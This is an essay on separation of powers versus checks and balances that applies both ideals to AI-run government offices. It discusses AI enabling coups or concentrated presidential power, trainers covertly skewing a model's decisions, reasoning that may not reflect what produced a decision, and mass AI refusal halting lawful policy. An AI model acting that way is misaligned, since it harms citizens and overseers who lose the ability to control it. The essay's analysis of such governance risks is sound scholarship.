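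Rome did separate some functions. Magistrates proposed laws but citizens voted on them, and large juries tried certain cases. The veto between colleagues did not depend on this separation, since two consuls or two tribunes had the same job. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform that his fellow tribune Tiberius Gracchus had proposed. Gracchus then persuaded the assembly to vote Octavius out of office, and no independent court could rule on whether the assembly had the right to do so.

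In 63 BC the consul Cicero gathered evidence that five men were plotting with the rebel Catiline. He put the matter to the Senate, which was not a court, and when it favoured death he had the men strangled in prison without a trial. A tribune could have vetoed the execution, but none did. Cicero had investigated the men, accused them and carried out the sentence. The prisoners needed a judge, because a veto could help them only if an official chose to use it. Many Romans also thought the execution was wrong, and five years later a law against killing citizens without trial drove Cicero into exile.

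In the opposite case, a hypothetical country follows the pure doctrine completely, so its three branches cannot veto, remove or overrule one another. The legislature bans the religious services of a small minority. The police arrest worshippers, and the courts give each a fair hearing before convicting them. The law is general, the legislators announced it in advance and every branch has kept to its own function, yet the result is oppressive. Prosecutors could decline to bring charges, but nobody can make them do so.

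A second problem with sealed branches is that even the ordinary work of a criminal court requires some power over another branch. Suppose a court acquits one of the worshippers and the jailer refuses to release him. If the courts have no power over the executive, the acquittal is only advice. A separationist can reply that obeying judgments is part of executing the law. That is a good reply, but it allows judges to give officials binding orders, so the branches are no longer sealed.

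A government with strictly separated branches may also find it hard to act. Baroš, Dufek and Kosař, in *Unpacking the separation of powers*, cite the Italian scholar Nicola Matteucci, who concluded that absolute separation paralyses government in normal times and leads to a change of regime in a crisis. The French Directory, whose branches had few lawful ways to resolve a conflict, fits this description. But few countries have come close to absolute separation, so his conclusion rests on a small number of cases.

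### Checks as the guardians of separation

On one reading of Madison, checks exist to keep the branches separate. He argued in 1788 that written boundaries between the branches would fail unless each had some control over the others. Kavanagh similarly sees checks as protecting this separation, though she also values them for curbing abuse of power in general.

The best argument that separation is the more basic ideal, and that checks exist to protect it, is that this view explains why checks are usually partial. A president can protect his office by vetoing laws, but if he could also write them, the check would destroy the separation it was meant to protect. The view is also supported by the fact that strictly separated branches have no way to stop an encroachment once it begins.

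Recent attacks on constitutions give some further support to the view that mutual checking is the more basic ideal. In Hungary under Viktor Orbán and in Poland under Jarosław Kaczyński's Law and Justice party, Baroš and colleagues found that governments mostly left the separate institutions standing. They concentrated their attacks on the constitutional courts and the judiciary, which could review their actions. In Venezuela, Presidents Chávez and Maduro first gained control of the courts, which removed an independent check, and then used them against a legislature that the opposition had won. The merging of functions came later, in March 2017, when the country's Supreme Court announced that it would take over the legislature's powers.

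However, these cases do not isolate checks cleanly. A government that fills a court with loyalists removes a check, but it also damages the independence judges need to decide ordinary cases.

The consuls are harder to explain on this view, and so is the ban on religious services. The consuls' vetoes made it harder for one man to rule Rome, though they protected no boundary between functions. The legislature that banned the services stayed within its function, but the worshippers have no one who can stop a bad law. Hamilton defended the president's veto partly as a way to stop such laws. Madison himself wrote in *The Federalist 51* that governments arrange even subordinate offices so that "each may be a check on the other". If separation were the only goal, there would be no reason to set one executive office against another.

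### Separate functions as a way to create rivals

Perhaps checking is the real goal, and governments separate functions because doing so produces good rivals. Rome's two consuls had the same work and the same electorate, so they could easily choose to cooperate. A judge with a secure post, a legislator who must seek re-election and an official who runs a department have different incentives and know different things. Separating their functions also makes them depend on one another.

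Sunstein defends separation and keeps checks out of his six prohibitions, yet he too values the rule against Congress enforcing its own laws because it gives prosecutors a chance to refuse. He admits that this can do harm, since officials who are lazy, corrupt or influenced by an industry can leave workers in danger by not enforcing a safety law. Whether this separation protects liberty therefore depends on how officials would use their discretion, and on whether liberty includes protection from employers and polluters as well as from the state.

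The most serious objection to treating separation as a means of checking is Waldron's point that a check works whatever kind of power each body holds. Modern states have many "quasi-judicial" bodies, which sit outside the courts but decide cases much as courts do. Critics often say that they make the threefold classification of powers obsolete. Waldron replies that this should not trouble anyone who cares only about checking, since a quasi-judicial body can check another body as well as a court can.

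A food agency might write a hygiene rule, inspect a bakery and decide that the baker has broken the rule. Suppose a separate commission must approve every fine and may refuse for any reason. The commission does check the agency, but no one independent of the rule and the accusation has a duty to hear the baker and decide whether he broke the rule. The commission could reject the fine because its members like his bread, or approve it because the treasury is short of money. Giving another body a veto would make a fine less likely, but the baker would still not get a hearing.

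The same problem arises when every check works and every branch agrees. In 1641 the English House of Commons was prosecuting the Earl of Strafford, a minister of Charles I, for treason before the House of Lords. When the case seemed likely to fail, the Commons turned to a bill of attainder, a statute that declares a named person guilty. Both houses passed it, the king reluctantly assented, and Strafford was executed two days later.

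The Commons, the Lords and the king could each have saved Strafford in 1641 by rejecting the bill of attainder against him. A defender of checks could fairly say that these checks failed because angry crowds had frightened the king and many of the lords, but that does not explain why the American Constitution forbids bills of attainder altogether. Even if both chambers of Congress and the president agree, unanimously and freely, that a named person deserves punishment, they may not pass a statute to punish him. The ban would be pointless if agreement among rival institutions were all that mattered.

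### Waldron's case for separation apart from checking

Waldron thinks that separation has a value of its own, but that the classic writers did little to explain it. In his view, Montesquieu often just repeated the claim that liberty disappears when powers are united. Waldron suspects that when modern lawyers need an argument for separation, they switch to the better-known arguments for dividing or checking power.

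Waldron begins his own argument with a story about Voltaire. A nobleman's servants lured Voltaire away from a duke's table and thrashed him while their master watched. When he complained, the authorities sent him to the Bastille. Waldron argues that even if Voltaire deserved the thrashing, we would still want a statute, passed well beforehand, that forbade what he had done, a hearing at which he could face his accusers, and then a formal decision about how and when to carry out the sentence.

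Waldron divides this kind of government into about ten steps. Representatives debate a policy in general terms, settle on a text and vote for it. The government publishes the rule, and people have time to adjust their lives and businesses to it while officials plan how to enforce it. Particular accusations arise only after that, and a court must hear them before anyone enforces a penalty. The steps give people chances to learn what the state expects of them and to respond, though they need not reduce how much the state does.

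On this account, each branch decides a different question, rather than all three approving the same decision. The legislature decides whether certain conduct should be punished, ideally without thinking of a particular person. The court decides whether the defendant engaged in that conduct. The executive decides how to administer the law, including whom to prosecute. The attainder condemned Strafford by name before his trial had reached a verdict, and three approvals of the attainder could not replace that verdict.

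Each function also has its own standards, which the habits of another branch can corrupt. Waldron's examples include "telephone justice" in the Soviet Union, where politicians phoned judges to influence their decisions. He adds that the executive can also suffer if it must debate the general merits of every policy when its job is to plan and act.

Checking plays only a small part in this argument. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule had listed the separation of powers among devices that make one official seek another's agreement, such as a rule that a president cannot declare war alone. Waldron replies that a separate legislature makes such a rule possible, but that this is "at best" a "side benefit" and would be a strange reason for separating the functions. He does not deny that checks matter, but he thinks they address a different concern.

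Separation can have some value even when one person does everything. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, judges in Diplock courts tried some criminal cases without a jury. A judge would carefully give himself the directions he would have given jurors, make findings of fact and, if he found the defendant guilty, sentence him. Nobody checked the judge at these stages, but the defendant could at least see which question he was answering. Waldron concedes that separation in thought alone is not enough, because someone who holds all the powers will be tempted to blur them.

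Waldron therefore does not think that separation, as a political principle, requires an elected assembly to make every rule. An agency may make rules if it keeps that work apart from its enforcement and hearings, as far as possible with different procedures and perhaps different staff. The hygiene agency could address much of his concern by reorganising itself, whereas Justice Gorsuch would want the rule-making returned to Congress.

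The hardest objection is that nobody should value a constitutional structure for itself. The legal scholar Aziz Huq writes in *Libertarian Separation of Powers* that these structures have no special aesthetic value and succeed only if they produce things people want, such as rights, welfare and democratic government. Waldron's argument is open to this objection because he appeals to liberty, dignity and respect to explain why the stages matter. If those values are what matter, separation is a means to them.

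A hearing before an impartial judge respects the accused whether or not it restrains any official, so separating functions has a purpose besides creating rivals. More worryingly, the ban on religious services could pass through every stage Waldron describes. He acknowledges that fanatical lawmakers may accept burdens on themselves, and that a law can single people out by race or sex while remaining general in form. Citizens under such a law know where they stand and can plead their case, but the law may still be intolerable.

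### Freedom from domination

If both ideals are means, something else must explain why they are worth having. Pettit is a leading defender of republicanism, the theory that people are free only when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. Laws protect citizens from private masters, but a state strong enough to enforce those laws could itself dominate citizens. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) answered that a state does not dominate people who share equally in controlling those in power.

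Dispersing power contributes to that control by preventing any one official from acting on his will alone. Pettit uses "separation of powers", "checks and balances" and Rome's "mixed constitution" as different names for one ideal of dispersed power. His theory explains why it was good to have two consuls, since a magistrate whose colleague can stop him is less like a master. It also explains why it is wrong to seal the branches off from one another, since a legislature that no other branch can stop from banning a minority's religion has that minority in its power, even in years when it leaves them alone.

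Pettit has to answer an old argument that dispersed government is impossible. The French jurist Jean Bodin held in 1576 that laws are commands and need a single commander, or they may contradict one another. Thomas Hobbes mockingly compared mixed government to a man with other men growing out of his sides. Pettit accepts that a state needs one final authority but denies that this authority must be a body within the state. He compares absolutists such as Bodin and Hobbes to a visitor who has seen all the Oxford colleges and asks where the university is. The colleges make up the university by working together under common rules. Similarly, the state itself can be sovereign when its parts produce one coherent body of law.

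This is a good answer to Bodin, but using one name for every kind of dispersal hides the choices between separation and checking. Giving judges a share in the president's veto, for example, would disperse power over legislation, but Hamilton feared that it would bias them when they later interpreted the law. To decide whether the change would reduce domination, Pettit would have to ask what a fair trial requires, and so would again have to distinguish between functions.

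His theory gives a reason to limit checks. If tenants are at the mercy of their landlords and a second chamber blocks every bill to protect them, its veto preserves domination by landlords even as it guards against domination by the state. Someone who valued checking for its own sake would not have this reason to limit the veto.

### Effective government

Other writers give the separation of powers a more constructive purpose. In *Prelude to the Separation of Powers*, Barber (2001) argued that the core of every version of the doctrine is the efficient allocation of function to form. Efficiency here means giving each task to an institution whose structure suits it, even if another arrangement would be faster or cheaper. In a later chapter, *The Separation of Powers*, Barber rejected accounts that make liberty the guiding purpose because he thought they depended on an unattractive view of the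 state. He argued instead that different institutions are good at identifying different aspects of the common good.

Kavanagh supports this approach by pointing out that nobody wants to hand out powers at random. If the only aim were to avoid concentrating power, a constitution could assign powers by lottery. The treasury might then hear bail applications while judges set the budget. Power dispersed this way could be well checked, but the arrangement would still be absurd because it would ignore what each institution is suited to do. Courts are suited to settling disputes because they are independent and hear both sides. A large elected assembly is suited to making general rules because it brings in many points of view and answers to the voters.

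Kavanagh then adds checks, because institutions that are good at a task may still abuse their power, and people who review their own decisions tend to be biased. She thinks separation and checks both serve the "joint enterprise of governing". A legislature relies on courts to interpret its statutes, and courts rely on the legislature for most of the law they apply. The branches therefore owe one another room to do their work and sometimes active support. This is compatible with separation, because the branches can work together without doing each other's jobs.

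Kavanagh's account explains several of the cases well. The sealed branches fail because they cannot work together, and Strafford's Parliament was badly suited to judging guilt. Her account explains the two consuls less well, since a second official with the same skills adds little to a division of labour. She would have to count him purely as a safeguard.

The main difficulty is that branches can cooperate in doing wrong. During the Second World War, the British home secretary detained Robert Liversidge without trial under a regulation that required "reasonable cause" to believe he had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, most of the judges in the House of Lords refused to examine whether the minister had such cause. Lord Atkin, dissenting, complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". The majority gave the executive wide latitude and support when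 Liversidge needed a judge to test the minister's reasons.

Kavanagh could reply that the judges neglected the supervisory half of their role. That seems right, but a judge cannot work out from the idea of a joint enterprise when to support the executive and when to resist it. Baroš and colleagues think that such positive purposes always lead back to disputed questions of political philosophy, whereas almost everyone in a liberal democracy wants to prevent tyranny. They conclude that no blueprint can reconcile separation with checking, and that each country must choose its own mixture.

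### Whether a check needs a separation

One institution can check another only if the two are separate, which is why Baroš and colleagues call separation "logically and conceptually more fundamental". But this argument does not show that the institutions must have different functions. Rome's two consuls could check each other even though they had the same functions.

A stronger argument depends on the kind of check. A veto needs no standard, so a consul could block a proposal because he disliked his colleague, but an auditor or a court reviewing an official's conduct has to compare it with a rule. If the reviewers could write the rule as they went along, they could approve or condemn anything, and their review would amount to a veto. The review would also fail if the person under review could write the rule, since a ministry that can redefine "allowable expenses" after spending the money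 will pass every audit. This kind of review therefore needs a separation between making a rule and applying it.

A rule can sometimes bind the people who wrote it. A committee that publishes its rules in January and cannot change them for pending cases is bound by them to some extent. A separate author is safer, because people who can change a rule may do so when it becomes inconvenient. Hobbes thought his sovereign was free of the laws because he could repeal any that troubled him.

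Judges also write part of the standard they apply. Kavanagh follows the legal philosopher John Gardner in distinguishing a legislature's power to make radically new law from the courts' power to develop existing law gradually. A court that fills a gap in a vague statute makes some law, and Waldron notes that the losing party may be bound by a rule that did not exist when it acted. Judicial review becomes more like a veto as the wording that judges apply becomes more open.

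A veto can exist without separate functions, but review under a rule requires them. In practice, separation also needs checks to last. These dependencies don't settle which ideal matters more, because something can be necessary without being more valuable than what it makes possible. The cases are better evidence. Strafford had three possible checks but his trial never reached a verdict, while the worshippers had fair trials but no check on the law that condemned them. More checks would not have cured the wrong done to Strafford, and more fair trials would not have cured the wrong done to the worshippers. This is a strong reason to treat the two ideals as separate means of protecting people from arbitrary power.

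### Posner and Vermeule's doubts

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think neither ideal now does much to restrain executives. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that only the executive can respond quickly enough to modern emergencies, so legislatures delegate broadly and judges defer. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress rejected a rescue plan and days later authorised the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on "troubled assets". The Treasury soon used much of the money to buy shares in banks instead.

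Posner and Vermeule think that politics keeps presidents from doing whatever they like. A president needs public support, and his party wants to win the next election. He also has to convince people that he will use his powers well, which he can do by appointing members of the other party or by publishing his reasons. They consider the fear of dictatorship exaggerated in a country like the United States and call it "tyrannophobia". They also see no point in regretting the loss of a separation that modern government cannot have, since "ought implies can".

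Waldron calls their criticism of Madison's reliance on ambition "devastating" and concedes that separation may be obsolete. But he thinks they identify separation too closely with Madison's checks. He replies that if government in distinct stages is no longer possible, people have still lost something and should know which dangers they are accepting.

He may have conceded too much. Posner and Vermeule's case is strongest for emergencies and large questions of policy, and even there it has exceptions, such as the Supreme Court's ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The separation still operates every day in ordinary criminal cases, where American prosecutors have to charge people under laws that a legislature has passed, and courts acquit some defendants.

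Politics also protects unpopular people poorly. Voters may punish a president for a recession, but they are unlikely to notice one baker's fine or one foreigner's detention, and they may approve of the detention, as the public approved of Strafford's execution. Elections work only if someone other than the government's supporters can enforce their rules.

In Venezuela, political pressure worked only briefly. The Supreme Court withdrew most of its ruling against the legislature within days, after protests at home and abroad. But by August 2017 a new assembly, elected in a vote the opposition boycotted, had taken over the legislature's powers. Voters achieved more in Poland, where they removed Law and Justice from government in 2023. But presidents the party had backed then used their constitutional powers to block much of the new government's attempt to undo the changes to the courts.

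## What each ideal asks of government offices run by AI

People inside the executive have often restrained it sooner than elections could. A president needs thousands of officials to carry out a decision, and some of them may refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. If AI systems did their work, Congress, the president and the courts would each keep the same function, but far fewer people could object from within.

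Strict separation of powers depends on controlling who does which work, under what instructions and with what information, and an office can control these more exactly with software than with people. An official who knows about a spending target may let it influence a decision on someone's claim, but an AI system that is never given the target cannot. Checks and balances, however, depend on someone having both the power to stop another's act and a reason to use it. An AI system can be given the power to object, but whoever trains and instructs it largely determines when it will use that power, and that person may be the official it is supposed to restrain.

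### A president's preferences in every office

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) predicted that AI would concentrate power in the American presidency in five ways, four of which would expand what a president can do. Constant AI-driven attacks would justify permanent emergency powers, automated surveillance would let the government punish every breach of the law, personalised propaganda would drown out critics, and secret military systems would act too fast for anyone to supervise.

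The fifth concerns control over the executive branch. Under unitary executive theory, which *Slaughter* strengthened in 2026, the president must control all executive power. But no president could supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein thinks even the most studious presidents had time for only twenty or thirty major issues and left the rest to officials.

AI could remove this limit. Staff would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to screen every memo, agenda and recommendation. The model could also supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label that the president had never thought about. Staff would occasionally show the president a few of its decisions to keep it accurate. Rozenshtein calls such a system a "cognitive proxy".

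Rozenshtein means this as a warning to supporters of the unitary executive. The Supreme Court has defended presidential control partly by arguing that the whole nation elects the president. By that reasoning, a model that applied the president's preferences to every decision would maximize democratic accountability. Rozenshtein finds this conclusion absurd, and suggests that bureaucratic delay, expert dissent and professional independence may be what prevents tyranny.

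It is less clear that the president would be in control. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model makes a million decisions a year, that its trainers have skewed one in every thousand towards their own views, and that the president reviews a hundred at random. The president would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the skewed decisions. One of Rozenshtein's own scenarios raises a similar doubt. An American military AI detects an intrusion into the electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes, but the president doesn't learn about it until breakfast.

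Full enforcement would also weaken a negative check, prosecutors' freedom not to bring charges. Rozenshtein points out that Congress sets harsh penalties expecting officials to overlook minor breaches. If a system detects every expired visa and opens a case for each one, the law becomes harsher than Congress intended, even though each branch has kept to its own function.

### What human staff contribute

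In a research agenda for the legal website Lawfare, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, set out four ways in which AI staff could weaken existing checks:

- Fewer officials would refuse unlawful orders. People may refuse because a later president could prosecute them or because they think the order is wrong. An AI system faces no prosecution, and unless the law requires otherwise, the three lawyers expect developers to train it to obey.
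- Fewer scandals would come out. Employees exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib and leaked the Pentagon Papers. Developers would build government AI to keep secrets, so officials might give it their most controversial work.
- The government could act before a court had time to stop it. People would then have to seek compensation afterwards, which is harder to get and may not repair the harm.
- Victims might not know who had acted. An AI system could hack a rival politician without revealing that it worked for the government.

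These are predictions, and the first depends on how developers train the systems. The human record is also mixed. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, an example cited in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought. But at My Lai in 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and the public learned of it only the following year.

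Staff can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that helping a president carry out his programme more effectively has real benefits, and they disagree among themselves about how far AI should run the government. They worry that the American system has depended on a partly independent workforce that the Constitution does not require.

### What the federal government uses now

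Rozenshtein's main example of how government already uses AI is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which the Trump administration launched in early 2025. He reported that DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to classify employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether the work employees described was essential. This is evidence that AI can help political appointees monitor staff. Rozenshtein also infers, from what the technology could do, that AI could apply a president's views to decisions about permits or benefits, but the DOGE example doesn't show this.

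The broadest figures come from an inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, released on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies in 2025, including 1,818 that agencies had deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Estimates of this number's growth differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent. The two probably start from different 2024 figures. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 uses for 2024, and 3,611 is 69 per cent more than that.

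The inventory is incomplete by design, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report ordinary commercial products together instead of listing each use. Brookings also notes that the inventory leaves out AI that DOGE deployed.

Agencies classed 445 of the listed uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. They must provide information on testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards for these uses. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. Most of these systems may be harmless, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they are.

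Agencies also classify their own uses of AI. Of the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 32 had lost their label as affecting rights or safety, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Many of these changes may have been correct, because the definition had become narrower. More than half of the 32 changes rested on the agency's own view that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

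The Social Security Administration lists 17 AI uses that support services and benefits processing, about half of its total. Much of the rest of the federal list is office work. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60 per cent of uses were still pilots or had not been deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch.

### An invented benefits authority

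A hypothetical, fully automated agency is enough to compare the two ideals. In this example, a national authority pays a housing allowance to families with low savings. One AI system drafts the detailed rules under the statute, a second decides claims, and a third hears appeals.

At first, a single team runs all three as copies of one model, with shared instructions to cut spending by 5 per cent. A mother appeals against a refusal and cites a rule that ignores money held in trust for a child. The system that refused her claim deletes the rule overnight, and the appeals system upholds the refusal the next morning. Strict separation would rule this out by requiring:

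- Separate mandates. One system writes general rules, another applies them to claims, and a third decides disputes about particular claims.
- Separate instructions. The spending target may guide the drafting system, but neither of the others receives it.
- Separate personnel. Different people configure and supervise each system, and nobody works on two of them.
- No rewriting of rules by the decider. The authority publishes its rules in advance, and the system that applies them cannot change them.

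These requirements would probably satisfy Waldron, though a strict separationist would also return the rule-making to the legislature.

The requirement of separate personnel is harder to interpret when the workers are software. Vile expected different colleagues and traditions to set institutions apart. If three copies of one model write the rules, decide cases and hear appeals, they lack those differences, even if separate teams supervise them. Giving each copy separate instructions still matters, much as a judge sitting without a jury can keep questions of fact apart from questions of law. But a fault in the model could affect all three tasks, so a cautious authority would use different models.

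Checks and balances would ask for something else:

- Power to suspend. Somebody outside the authority can halt a rule or a batch of decisions.
- Access to records. That person can see the claims, the reasons for each decision and the instructions that each system received, without relying on the authority to select them.
- Independence. The authority and its minister cannot dismiss or reconfigure the checker, or cut off its money.
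- A reason to object. Madison relied on officials' ambition, but an AI system has no career to protect. The reason has to come from its instructions or from people who gain by finding mistakes, such as opposition legislators and claimants' lawyers.

Suppose the minister responds to complaints by adopting the whole first list. Three units now use different models and have their own staff and instructions. The drafting system writes a rule that counts a child's trust fund as the parents' savings, although the statute exempts it. The second system applies the rule correctly and refuses 400 families a day. The third upholds every refusal, because its mandate is to check whether the decision followed the published rule.

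Each system has kept to its own function, and the families still lose money the statute entitles them to. Nobody outside can suspend the rule. The minister controls the records, can dismiss all three heads of unit, and judges each unit by its speed. If a court stops the rule after sixty days, the authority will have refused 24,000 families. If an independent inspector with the power to suspend rules had spotted the mistake after three days, the number would have been 1,200.

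The inspector's power would be a form of blending, since it gives an outsider a share in making rules. The minister could avoid this by letting the appeals system disregard any rule that contradicts the statute, as Hamilton wanted judges to disregard unconstitutional laws. This would help, but only for families who appeal. If one family in ten appeals, the authority will still wrongly refuse 360 families a day.

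### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The best-developed proposal for government AI is that it should refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, systems that can do computer-based tasks much as a human expert would, should be loyal to the people they work for only within legal limits. They call agents without such limits "AI henchmen". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, which holds people accountable for crimes they commit on an employer's behalf.

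AI makes this urgent because it can leave an injured person with nobody to sue. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. But an AI warden is not a "person" under that statute. The medical staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them, and the state itself is immune in the example.

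Congress could close part of this gap by making the government pay for harm its AI causes, a possibility the 2026 agenda raises. O'Keefe and colleagues also want to prevent harm by banning AI from certain government roles unless it demonstrably follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that testers should verify that an agent obeys the law even when someone tells it not to.

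A supporter of the pure doctrine could accept this proposal, because refusal is a negative check. A drafting system that declines to write the rule about children's trusts takes no part in another branch's work. Refusing also supports separation by keeping the executive within the laws the legislature made.

One technical difficulty, which *Law-Following AI* concedes, is that current training methods often fail, so an agent may break the law even if everyone involved wants it to comply. Rozenshtein lists law-following AI as one possible remedy but notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

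The other difficulty is deciding what the law requires. Suppose the statute exempts only savings "not available to the family". Lawyers may disagree about whether a child's trust counts as available. If the system follows the government lawyers' reading, it will refuse only what they already consider illegal, but if it follows its own, it takes over some of a court's work. It could ask a court first, but few courts could answer thousands of such questions a day.

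Law-following AI would also enforce a bad law faithfully. In the earlier example of a country that bans a minority's religious services, it would find the worshippers faster than human police could, and no officer would choose to ignore them.

### Reports to Congress and obedience to courts

The 2026 agenda also asks whether executive AI could report abuses to Congress, answer subpoenas automatically or update committees in real time. In the benefits authority, a daily report showing that refusals had risen by 400 would give legislators the access to records that they lacked under the minister's design. They would still need a reason to act. Levinson and Pildes would expect mainly the opposition to have one, so it would help to send the reports to the minority party as well.

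Such reports might also discourage officials from using AI for honest but sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a more modest version, in which one AI system audits another without revealing secrets to the committee.

Automatic compliance with court orders would solve a problem that the pure doctrine leaves open, which is that a jailer could ignore an acquittal. If a judge ordered the authority to pay a family, the system would pay. But somebody would still have to confirm that the order was genuine and work out what it required, and a mistaken order might take effect before a higher court could correct it. After *CASA*, an order also generally protects only the people who sued, unless they brought a class action, so the system could obey a judge in one family's case and refuse 399 other families the same day.

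Legislatures and courts might keep up with the executive better if they had their own AI tools. The agenda suggests that preserving the balance may require faster progress on such tools, especially for the judiciary. Congress could use them to draft precise limits on executive AI, and judges could use them to examine decisions in bulk. A court tool that compared the authority's refusals with the statute might find the problem with children's trusts within hours.

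The tools would help most where the obstacle is a lack of time or expertise, as Wald thought it was for Congress. They would also need information that the executive had not selected. Even an excellent tool given only the authority's own summaries will report that each decision followed the published rule, whether or not it did.

### Forethought's rules for deployment

Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively and that the law treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court, and Congress's auditors would have more capacity to inspect AI in national security work. The organisation argues that AI is easier to audit than people because it produces a written trail. That is plausible for actions such as payments and messages, but a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may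 not reflect what produced the decision.

An earlier report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), proposed stricter rules for the most dangerous uses. Under these rules, government AI would not serve partisan interests, the armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The report concerns systems far more capable than those available in 2025, so it is not evidence that such a coup is possible now.

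The last two rules divide power without separating functions, and they could work even if nobody had a veto. But two generals with equal forces can still conspire, and two suppliers can both comply with the same unlawful demand.

Forethought accepts that some of its rules would slow the adoption of AI and takes that drawback seriously, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only a little, and logging is probably one of them. Requiring several people to authorise each use of force could reduce capability more in a fast-moving conflict, although that is also where one person's mistake or ambition could do the most damage.

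### Anthropic's "many hands"

Some AI developers already train their models to refuse certain requests from people in power. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

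The document gives three tests of legitimacy: whether someone is gaining or using power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Its examples of illegitimate conduct include ignoring judicial rulings and indefinitely postponing required elections.

Claude's support for checks goes beyond law-following AI, because the document says that this support need not depend on what the law requires. If a compliant legislature abolished judicial review of benefit decisions, Claude might have grounds to refuse where a system that only followed the law would not. But Anthropic generally wants Claude to raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking drastic action alone. The approach could therefore replace some of the check that officials provide by refusing orders, but little of the check they provide by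 leaking.

The document's reach is also limited, because Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An agency might therefore use a model with different limits. Anthropic also warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not behave as intended. According to Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*, the document is a tool for shaping a model's behaviour and not a source of legal liability, so a family that lost its allowance could not sue over Claude's failure to refuse.

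### The objection that refusal is unelected power

An AI system that can refuse officials has some power over them, and nobody elected it or the company that trained it. A commentator on Lawfare asked who has the authority to grant constitutional authority, and contrasted Anthropic's constitution for its AI with a real constitution, which limits rulers to protect the people they rule. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the *California Law Review*, objects that we reserve the privilege of conscientious refusal for people with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

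Scale makes the objection more serious. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order and decides independently. About 50 will refuse. If 1,000 copies of one model all respond alike, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them refuse and a 95 per cent chance that none does. A refusal by every copy could halt a lawful policy throughout the government, while no refusals would remove the check entirely. The contrast is smaller in practice because officials influence one another and copies may respond differently. Using models from several suppliers would reduce it further.

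Defenders can point out that refusing is a weaker power than ruling, since Claude can decline to draft an order but cannot issue one. This resembles Montesquieu's distinction between preventing and enacting. The reply only partly succeeds, because legislators who expect a veto change their bills in advance, and officials who depend on an AI system will likewise ask for what they expect it to accept.

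Another reply is that the limits should come from law instead of a company's values. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the early 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse images of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples. Many people took this as proof that developers were imposing their own politics. Limits drawn from enacted law have a better claim to obedience because elected representatives made it and can change it. The objection then applies mainly where the law is unclear or where a model refuses something lawful.

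Officials can also override a refusal by doing the work themselves or using another system. Anthropic does not want Claude to use illegitimate means to resist people with proper authority who try to stop or retrain it. But a refusal that is easy to override does little to restrain officials. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists, among recent strains on American checks, government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against misuse. But if an agency has dismissed its human staff, a refusal may be very hard to override, and the AI company gains influence.

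We accept refusals from unelected judges and civil servants partly because others can review them. An AI system's refusals could be reviewed too. A statute could set the grounds on which the authority's drafting system may refuse, and require each refusal to be sent to a court and a legislative committee with the full record. It could also let the minister override a refusal by a signed order, which the court could suspend. The minister could then still insist on counting children's trusts as savings, but the families would have a named official to sue.

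## Systems of AI agents built on separated powers

The imaginary benefits authority, with its separate AI systems for rules, claims and appeals, is a small multi-agent system. Developers also build such systems for private work, where one AI agent may plan a project, another carry it out and a third inspect the result. Separate roles do not create a check if each agent simply passes its work along. Developers usually add a check through a gate, a stage at which one agent may approve or reject another's output. That agent has what Montesquieu called the power to prevent.

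### Seven governments as workflows

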